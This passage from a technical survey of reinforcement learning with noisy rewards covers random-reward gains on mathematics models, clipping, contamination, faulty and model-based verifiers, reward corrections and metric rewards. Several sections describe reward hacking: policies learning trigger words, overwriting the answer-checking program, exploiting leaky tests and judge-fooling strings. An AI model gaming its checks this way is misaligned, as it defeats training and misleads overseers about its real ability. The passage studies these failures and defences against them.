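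The claim that the reward hardly matters does not hold outside the original domain. Even within that domain, Kiegeland and Kreutzer could not reproduce the gain from a constant reward. Their results also weaken the claim about low-ranked tokens, because a higher temperature or a baseline moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. Choshen and colleagues had found no such benefit from a baseline in their translation system, where subtracting a constant to make the average reward zero stopped learning.

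### Random rewards in mathematics

A similar dispute began in 2025 over language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025, *Spurious Rewards*) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500, where its accuracy before training was 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and assigning rewards by coin flip raised it by 21.4. Rewarding every response that put an answer in the required box raised it by 13.8 points, and even rewarding wrong answers improved accuracy.

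A constant reward cannot serve as a control in GRPO training, because outputs in a group all get an advantage of zero when their rewards are equal. Shao and colleagues confirmed this by setting the probability of a reward to zero, which left the model unchanged. When they assigned rewards at random with probabilities of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, accuracy eventually rose by about 15 to 20 points.

Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, although correct rewards helped some of them. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference between model families to what they call code reasoning, which means writing Python code in a solution without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its solutions. Those solutions were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the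 rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 per cent for the rest, but only 28.0 fits the overall accuracy.) Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6 per cent.

Two interventions suggest that code reasoning causes part of the improvement. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models. When Shao and colleagues withheld the format reward from responses containing the word "python", the reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

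This explains what the model does better after training, but not why random rewards would favour code. Random rewards are right and wrong equally often, so the verifier has a $J$ of 0, and Rad and colleagues' mean-field analysis predicts no systematic change.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues proposed that the clipping GRPO takes from PPO gives training with random rewards a consistent direction. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 when the batch is sampled and the clipping range is 0.2. The limits are then 0.72 and 1.08, but no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards pull a token's probability back towards the permitted range once it has left, so they can raise this token's probability from below 0.72 but never lower it from above the upper limit. A token that starts at 0.1 has limits of 0.08 and 0.12, so its probability can be pulled back from either side. The net effect favours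 tokens that were already very likely and, on this account, habits such as code reasoning.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three different ways, accuracy and code reasoning did not show the same rise over 650 steps. Runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some improved and others declined by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same training settings and found nearly the opposite: accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens at any point in training. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping gives no useful signal.

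The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping because it compares only the sizes of the two parts. Under random rewards, the larger part averages to zero, while a bias accumulates. If the correction always had the same sign, it would outweigh noise 17 times its size after about 300 outputs. The runs without clipping vary from seed to seed, so a few improved runs do not prove a general tendency.

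Chen and colleagues also tested whether peakiness could cause the gain in accuracy. Entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. On harder problems, a policy could become very peaked without becoming more accurate. Peakiness by itself therefore does not explain the gain in these models either.

### Contamination and poor prompts

Another explanation is benchmark contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, summarises the main evidence. Given the first 60 per cent of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises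 that random and other uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Results from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, support the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the training data of all the models Shao and colleagues used, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

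Memorised answers cannot be the full explanation, however. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling answers. When they retold the problems with a different narrative, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised particular answers and also learned methods tied to familiar wording.

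Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama, but found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, sharply lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Training could therefore raise accuracy just by getting the models used to the template. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already learned to follow such prompts, improved only slightly.

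Shao and colleagues report an example of this sensitivity in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to their paper. Using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt improved the model's performance by 19.4 per cent, apparently meaning percentage points. This was nearly as much as random rewards added, and it required no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations to show how they differed.

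### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help strong models because most of a strong model's sampled answers are right, so fewer wrong answers can get a reward by accident. They define damage as the advantage that correct answers in a group should have received but did not. For a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are right, coin-flip rewards cause an expected damage of

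$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, this is 4 when 8 are right and 0.94 when 15 are right. Chen and colleagues use this decline to explain why strong models improve more often and fluctuate less.

The formula supports only the claim about fluctuation. It is symmetric, so the expected damage is the same for a model with one right answer out of 16 as for a model with 15. But $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ is also the total advantage that correct answers would receive from perfect rewards. Random rewards therefore remove the whole signal on average, however strong the model is, and nothing in the calculation would make accuracy rise.

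Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model R1. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. When they trained models on difficult AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving much, while the distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training.

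These results show that the effect is not confined to Qwen2.5-Math. They don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama and the model that taught the distilled version. The small Qwen model's failure suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the effect, although Shao and colleagues saw that model improve under random rewards, but only after 100 steps.

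### The same rewards for two versions of a model

The most recent study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), avoids contamination by generating new arithmetic problems. It compares two saved versions of OLMo 2. One comes from the end of pre-training, which used mainly web text. The other comes from slightly later, after the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, which used selected and more task-focused text. Each version produced a set of answers. The researchers assigned random rewards to these answers, then trained each version on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

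| Source of answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training version | Pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training version | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training version | Pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training version | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training version gained more from the same answers and rewards. Both versions had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident, so that number cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but does not yet use reliably. They also conclude that neither contamination nor a particular mechanism such as clipping fully explains the gains.

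Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. With random tokens alone, accuracy never went above 23 per cent. The model could not learn arithmetic from random tokens, but it could practise the format and style of a solution.

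The best runs overstate the typical gain. In the second row of the table, the run that reached 80.0 per cent accounts for almost all of the mean gain, and the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Choosing a run by its test accuracy also uses information about correctness that the rewards did not contain. The mean gain of 13.7 points in the last row is better evidence, because one lucky run cannot produce it. But it does not necessarily mean that random rewards favour correct answers. A model that starts at 13.5 per cent can lose at most 13.5 points but gain many more, so undirected drift could raise the average.

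The dispute is unresolved. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, having left the explanation to future work in the first version, and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Gupta and Joshi, writing after that revision, still count the mechanism among the open questions because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are partly compatible, since familiar problems, code reasoning and mid-training all concern what a model can already do, while clipping and chance concern how an uninformative reward could bring it out. The direction of the change is the least certain part, because the two groups that switched clipping off on the same model disagree about the result.

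### What a control has to match

A gain under a noisy reward is evidence of robustness to noise only if a constant-reward or random-reward control fails to produce it. For example, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Suppose a faulty verifier had raised it by 25 points. Without the control, the verifier would seem to achieve 86 per cent of the gain from correct rewards. Relative to random rewards, however, it would have added only 3.6 points, which is 47 per cent of the 7.7 that correct rewards added. This subtraction is only a rough guide, because gains from different causes need not add up.

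The same caution applies to the simulated star ratings of Nguyen and colleagues. The gain shrank as noise increased, which is evidence that the ratings mattered. The small gain that remained at five times the human variance could have come from either the ratings or the extra training.

A constant reward is an informative control only for algorithms that still update on it, such as REINFORCE without a baseline. Random rewards also produce updates with GRPO. They should have the same share of ones as the real reward, since that share affects how often a group has unequal rewards and how large the advantages are. Shuffling the real rewards within each group matches the share exactly. More than one run is needed because results with random rewards vary so much between runs.

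A random-reward control can miss gains that don't come from better problem-solving. If a verifier accepts any answer in a box, a policy may improve its score simply by learning to use the box, which random rewards may not teach it. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend adding a format-reward control and testing on several model families and on problems newer than the models. In their survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, including many that flipped correct rewards or trained on wrong labels. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at ICML in 2026 also recommends such controls.

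The control also needs the same prompt, number of steps and rule for choosing the final model as the main experiment. If researchers keep the checkpoint with the best validation score, they select for quality even when the reward is random. A control without that selection would make the real reward look more useful than it is.

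## Experiments with faulty verifiers in mathematics and code

Researchers can test the effects of reward errors more cleanly in mathematics and programming than in translation, because they can start from a verifier they trust. They corrupt a known share of its outputs during training, then score the trained policy with the original verifier. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

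### Four ways to flip a verdict

Plesner and colleagues trained language models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and the reward for a program was the share of tests it passed. They reversed test results with a probability of 10 per cent in four different patterns, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. The table gives the average reward on 90 other problems at the end of training, measured with correct test results, with the number of training runs in brackets.

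| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All three results for one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| A single result | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Errors that affected all 16 programs alike barely lowered Qwen3 8B's score, while errors in individual programs lowered it by two to three points.

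A likely reason is that independent errors cause updates in groups where all the programs are equally good, which become common as the policy improves. If all 16 programs are correct, an error that they share leaves their rewards equal, and GRPO makes no update. If each verdict instead has an independent 0.1 probability of being flipped, 81 per cent of such groups contain at least one wrong verdict. If exactly one verdict is wrong, that program gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26, so the policy moves sharply away from a correct program. These updates cancel out on average, but they add noise on problems that should have produced no update.

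Many of the comparisons rest on one or two runs, and another experiment by Plesner and colleagues indicates how much single runs vary. They set the false-positive (FP) and false-negative (FN) rates separately, using the two shared decisions per group described earlier. Swapping the two rates here leaves the distribution of advantages practically unchanged, yet the best score was 0.860 with FN = 0.5 and FP = 0.15, and 0.886 with the rates swapped. Single runs can therefore differ by 2.6 points by chance.

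### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues also raised the error rate for whole-group flips, training Qwen3 8B three to six times at each rate. The scores below are averages of two evaluations late in training. The model scored 0.487 before training.

| Flip probability | J | Score | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
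| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

With up to 30 per cent noise, the losses are small, but the intervals are wide enough to include losses of about four points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so results on new problems could differ more. At 50 per cent noise, the runs varied so much that the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores.

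The pattern fits the mean-field prediction that errors slow training without changing its direction. A policy that learns 40 per cent as fast can still get close to the best score on easy problems if training is long enough, but training ends before one that learns 20 per cent as fast gets there. A brief check on multiple-choice science questions is also consistent with this prediction. The score rose from 0.540 to a best of 0.600 with correct rewards and 0.603 with 30 per cent flips, but there was only one run of each.

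Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, found similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for all answers to some of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent with 40 per cent of questions reversed, compared with 75.85 per cent without errors. With 50 per cent reversed, which serves as a random-reward control, the model did not learn. Random rewards have helped other Qwen models on MATH-500, but the failure of this control suggests that the gain at 40 per cent came from the information in the rewards and not from training as such.

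In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30 per cent of questions. $J$ is then 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. Almost all the training studies in the survey used Qwen models, so the tolerance they report may not hold for other model families.

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on a harder set of programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight programs, no KL penalty, and verdicts that flipped separately for each program. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of 594 validation problems at the first attempt.

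| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ predicted whether accuracy rose or fell. The size of the gain was roughly proportional to $J$, at 73 per cent of the error-free gain for $J=0.7$ and 40 or 23 per cent for $J=0.3$. But accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment cannot show whether the noisy runs would eventually have matched the error-free one.

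At the same $J$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the long-run speeds that their equation predicts, but those speeds are higher for the verifier that makes only false positives. A better explanation is that most answers were wrong throughout this experiment, which is when the equation predicts more harm from false positives.

The near-total collapse at $J=-0.1$ is more severe than the equation would predict for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer and longer answers. Their software gave zero reward to any answer it cut off, which would have added false negatives and lowered $J$ further.

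Random errors did much more damage in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The training setup may explain part of the difference. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts for individual answers, trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty, and left out PPO's clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points. With a KL penalty, noise that would otherwise only delay learning can cause a lasting loss in performance, and Plesner's and Rad's groups both trained without one.

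### A false positive the policy can learn to trigger

Unlike random errors, systematic verifier errors give a policy a pattern to learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested such errors by training models on generated arithmetic problems with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 85.6 per cent after training with a correct verifier and 0.6 per cent when the trigger word was "python". It levelled off at 64.3 per cent when the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

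The damage tracked the product of how often the policy produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought. If 1 per cent of answers initially contain the trigger, 15 per cent of groups of 16 include at least one answer with it. If only one answer in 10,000 contains it, about one group in 625 includes one, and the policy may become accurate before it has had much chance to learn the trigger.

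The extra reward from a trigger depends on how accurate the answers containing it are. Suppose answers with the trigger are right 20 per cent of the time and other answers 80 per cent. If the trigger always works, the average rewards are 1 and 0.8, so training favours the trigger and accuracy falls towards 20 per cent. If it works half the time, the average reward for answers with the trigger is only 0.6, and training reduces its use. If the trigger always works but is just an opening word that does not affect accuracy, the policy can add it to every answer without getting worse. Every reward is then 1, so all advantages are zero and accuracy stops improving. These three cases would account for the collapse, the unexploited trigger and the plateau, respectively.

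The verifier's error rates at the start of training are a poor guide to its later ones. If 1 per cent of wrong answers contain the trigger, FP is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99. Once every answer contains it, the same verifier has an FP of 1 and a $J$ of 0.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) gives a less artificial example of how starting frequency matters. In its number puzzles, the policy could overwrite the program that checked its answers. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward stalled. Six models were first trained to imitate worked solutions, only 1.2 per cent of which contained the cheat. Two of these six, both from the Qwen family, began cheating within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all, even after seeing the examples. Llama therefore seems slower than Qwen to learn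 this exploit, although it is less tolerant of random flips.

Systematic false negatives also change what a policy writes, because it can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese. This sort of change does not affect the mathematics. However, if false negatives cover a whole type of problem, the policy cannot avoid them, and its accuracy plateaus.

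### Wrong answer keys and leaky tests

A systematic error can also affect a single problem, as when its answer key is wrong. The damage then depends on whether the policy ever produces the incorrect answer listed in the key. Suppose 8 of 16 sampled answers are correct, 4 share a common mistake and 4 are wrong in other ways. If the key lists an answer that none of the samples match, all rewards are zero and there is no update. If it lists the common mistake, those 4 answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other 12, including the 8 correct ones, get −0.58.

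In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers, which are the more harmful kind of key. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The trained policy was also less likely than the untrained one to find a correct answer in several attempts.

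Experiments that train on wrong answer keys need careful checking because some of those keys may be correct. When the researchers built wrong keys from a model's rejected answers, 16.4 per cent turned out to be correct, either because the original key was incomplete or because the checker did not recognise an equivalent answer. An experimenter who overlooks these cases trains on more correct keys than intended and overestimates how much error the policy tolerates.

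Completely wrong answer keys lower accuracy by less than ten points, while a single trigger word reduces it to almost zero, probably because the trigger generalises better. It earns a reward on every problem, so each success reinforces its use, whereas the wrong answer to one problem is usually useless on the next.

Incomplete unit tests can be equally hard to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Zhang compared training with MBPP's original tests, which accept some wrong programs, and with stricter ones. According to the survey, training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but results on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The training reward alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well the policy wrote programs.

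### Models as verifiers

Many tasks have no answer key or unit tests, so developers use language models as judges. These judges make systematic errors that recur across problems. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when trained with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. This is the usual sign of over-optimisation, although there was only one run with each judge.

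Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of correct programs, but the weaker judge had lower precision, which is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Precision depends on the policy as well as the judge. A judge that accepts 20 per cent of incorrect programs and rejects 5 per cent of correct ones has a precision of 95 per cent when 80 per cent of the programs are correct, but 76 per cent when only 40 per cent are. The weaker judge's low precision may therefore be partly due to the poor policy trained with it.

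Gupta and Joshi review several studies with more severe failures, in which policies ended up producing little but empty answers or stock phrases with no solution, because the judge approved them. In one experiment on mathematics problems, this happened in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. A judge with good average accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore still be unsafe as a reward.

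Average accuracy is a rough guide to whether a judge will improve a policy. *VerifyBench* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that judges with 81 per cent accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while those with 92 per cent or more improved it. But researchers usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, and the policy's answers change during training.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of such a change can be. It tested a judge that had no answer key on outputs from generators of different strength. The judge correctly rejected 68 per cent of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong one's. Since $J$ is the share of wrong answers rejected minus the false-negative rate, it was at most 0.17 for the strong generator. A policy that improves during training may similarly make a useful judge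 nearly useless, but the study compared separate generators and did not follow a single policy through training.

In some training runs, the reward becomes less accurate over time. When a policy graded its own answers by majority vote, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In a study where a model graded medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

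### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, it is possible to adjust the rewards instead of replacing the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\hat r$ with the rescaled reward mentioned earlier:

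$$\tilde r=\frac{\hat r-\text{FP}}{1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}}$$

With a false-positive rate (FP) of 0.1 and a false-negative rate (FN) of 0.2, the corrected reward is $0.9/0.7=1.29$ for an accepted answer and $-0.1/0.7=-0.14$ for a rejected one. The verifier accepts 80 per cent of correct answers, so their average reward is $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$. It accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers, so their average is $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14=0$. The corrected reward therefore equals the true reward on average. However, the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers is $1/J$, where $J=1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$. This gap grows to 10 at $J=0.1$, which makes the updates very noisy.

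The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by FN if the verifier accepts the answer and by FN − 1 if the verifier rejects it. In the example, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers then have an average weight of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and wrong ones have $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$, which is $-J$. On average, training pushes down only the wrong answers, and the correct ones gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

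Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier, the small language model TinyV. For example, suppose a rule accepts 600 answers and rejects 400. If TinyV accepts 15 of 40 sampled rejections, about 150 of the 400 are false negatives, and the estimated rate is $150/(600+150)=0.2$. This estimate assumes that every answer the rule accepts is correct, which is reasonable for strict rules but not for lenient judges.

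Neither correction works if GRPO normalises the rewards afterwards, because normalisation cancels any added constant or scaling. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in the objective in place of the normalised advantages.

This makes it hard to tell why the corrections help. The backward formula amounts to REINFORCE with a baseline of FP and steps $1/J$ times as long. The forward weights, $\hat r-(1-\text{FN})$, are the observed reward with a baseline of 1 − FN. Neither correction changes the direction of the average REINFORCE update, which was already right for errors of this kind. A correction can still reduce variance through its baseline, and the backward version restores the reward's strength relative to a KL penalty. But comparing it with ordinary GRPO also tests the effect of dropping normalisation.

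In the test with the largest gain, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the format of the answer. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 20.3 per cent to 17.6 per cent after training without a correction, but rose to 31.2 per cent with the backward correction and 31.9 per cent with the forward one. By the mean-field analysis, the uncorrected policy should also have improved, because $J$ was positive for both answer formats (0.75 and 0.35). Its decline suggests that the training setup contributed to the gap between the corrected and uncorrected runs.

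With a real rule-based checker and no added errors, the forward correction produced smaller gains, from 1.4 to 2.4 points on average across four models. Using TinyV's verdicts to directly overturn the rule's rejections gave a lower average than the rule alone for three of the four models, and using a language model as the only judge gave the lowest average for all four. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics from a related correction, with reward models as verifiers and error rates estimated from a labelled sample.

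The estimates need not be exact. With a true false-negative rate of 0.2, the forward correction worked about equally well for estimates between 0.1 and 0.3. The backward correction got worse when the estimated rates were too high, because overestimates make its denominator too small.

Both corrections always give an accepted answer a higher value than a rejected one, so if the answer key for a problem is wrong, the corrected updates still favour the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on their wrong keys even when they supplied the true error rates. An exploitable false positive should cause similar problems, since answers containing the trigger would still get the higher value, but according to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against one.

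### Stronger and hardened verifiers

The more common remedy is a better verifier. Rule-based checkers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones because of notation or formatting. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. A second verifier that checks only the rejected answers can recover some of the correct ones with less computation than checking every answer.

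TinyV does this, and its developers report larger gains from it than Cai and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues (2026) run a rule first and then a model. xVerify, a trained model, compares answers much more accurately than the popular rule-based checker Math-Verify. The table gives the results as Gupta and Joshi report them, along with two remedies for exploitable false positives.

| Remedy | Effect in training | Cost or limit |
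|---|---|---|
| TinyV rechecks rejected answers | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step; false-positive rate not reported |
| A rule, then a model | Gain of 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| xVerify instead of Math-Verify | Gain of 0.8 points | A model has to check the answers |
| Judge retrained on known triggers | Prevented all eight collapses | A new search still finds triggers that work |
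| Trusted verifier on every tenth step | Turned plateaus into delays | Did not prevent collapse |

xVerify's small gain shows that an improvement in accuracy on a fixed test set may do little for the policy. Many of the extra answers that it judges correctly may come from problems where the rule already provided enough signal.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then hardened the judge by training it to reject answers containing them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that made the hardened judges accept 8.75 to 31 per cent of wrong answers. The policies in this experiment did not discover these strings, but a longer run or a different policy might.

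Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a trusted one on some training steps. They had to do this on every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. The trusted verifier does not reward the trigger, but it does not penalise a correct answer that contains it.

Closing a known loophole can be simpler. On a logic benchmark, policies were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the given examples correctly, so they learned to list the labels one by one. A redesigned checker kept the gap between its reward and the true reward near zero. Zhang used a small sample of programs per problem to predict which MBPP tests would accept wrong code, and found that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

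These repairs depend on someone finding the loophole first. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. They found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

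## Automatic metrics as rewards, checked by people and by other metrics

An automatic metric makes only systematic errors. Translation and summarisation, unlike mathematics and programming, have no trusted verifier to measure the damage these errors do in training, so researchers need to check the results with human evaluation or another metric.

### Rewards that count matching words

Google tried policy-gradient training in 2016 while building the neural network for its translation service. As *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) explains, BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the reward was a variant called GLEU. It counts all sequences of one to four words in the output and the reference. If $m$ of them match,

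$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{m}{n_{\text{output}}},\ \frac{m}{n_{\text{reference}}}\right)$$

Like smoothed BLEU, GLEU can score a wrong translation above a correct one. For the reference "the meeting was put off until Monday", the same sentence ending in "Friday" scores 18/22, or 0.82, while the correct translation "they postponed the meeting to Monday" scores 4/22, or 0.18.

Google first trained its networks by imitation, then on a mixture of imitation and GLEU. On English–French, the second stage raised the average BLEU of single networks from 38.95 to 39.92. On English–German, it raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development data but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set. Google could already get part of the French gain with less computation, by adjusting its search for the best translation to correct for length and for untranslated parts of the source. On the development data,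 training on GLEU added 1.7 points without these adjustments but only 0.8 with them.

Google then combined eight networks of each kind, and raters fluent in both languages scored 500 English–French translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, imitation only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after training on GLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
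| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* gives three possible reasons why human scores did not improve: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match human judgments of quality. The table allows a rough check of the first two. Moving from the phrase-based to the neural system added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 to the human score, so at the same rate a gain of 0.81 BLEU points should have added 0.14. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.06, and 500 sentences would probably have revealed a gain of that size. But the rate comes from comparing two very different kinds of system and may not hold for similar ones. Google left the GLEU stage out of its experiments on production data because it doubted that the translations had really improved.

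Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) got a clearer result with summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, they trained a network to summarise news articles, using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure how many single words and word pairs a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. The baseline was the score of the summary the network wrote by always choosing the most likely word.

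For 100 articles, five crowd workers per summary rated readability and relevance from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

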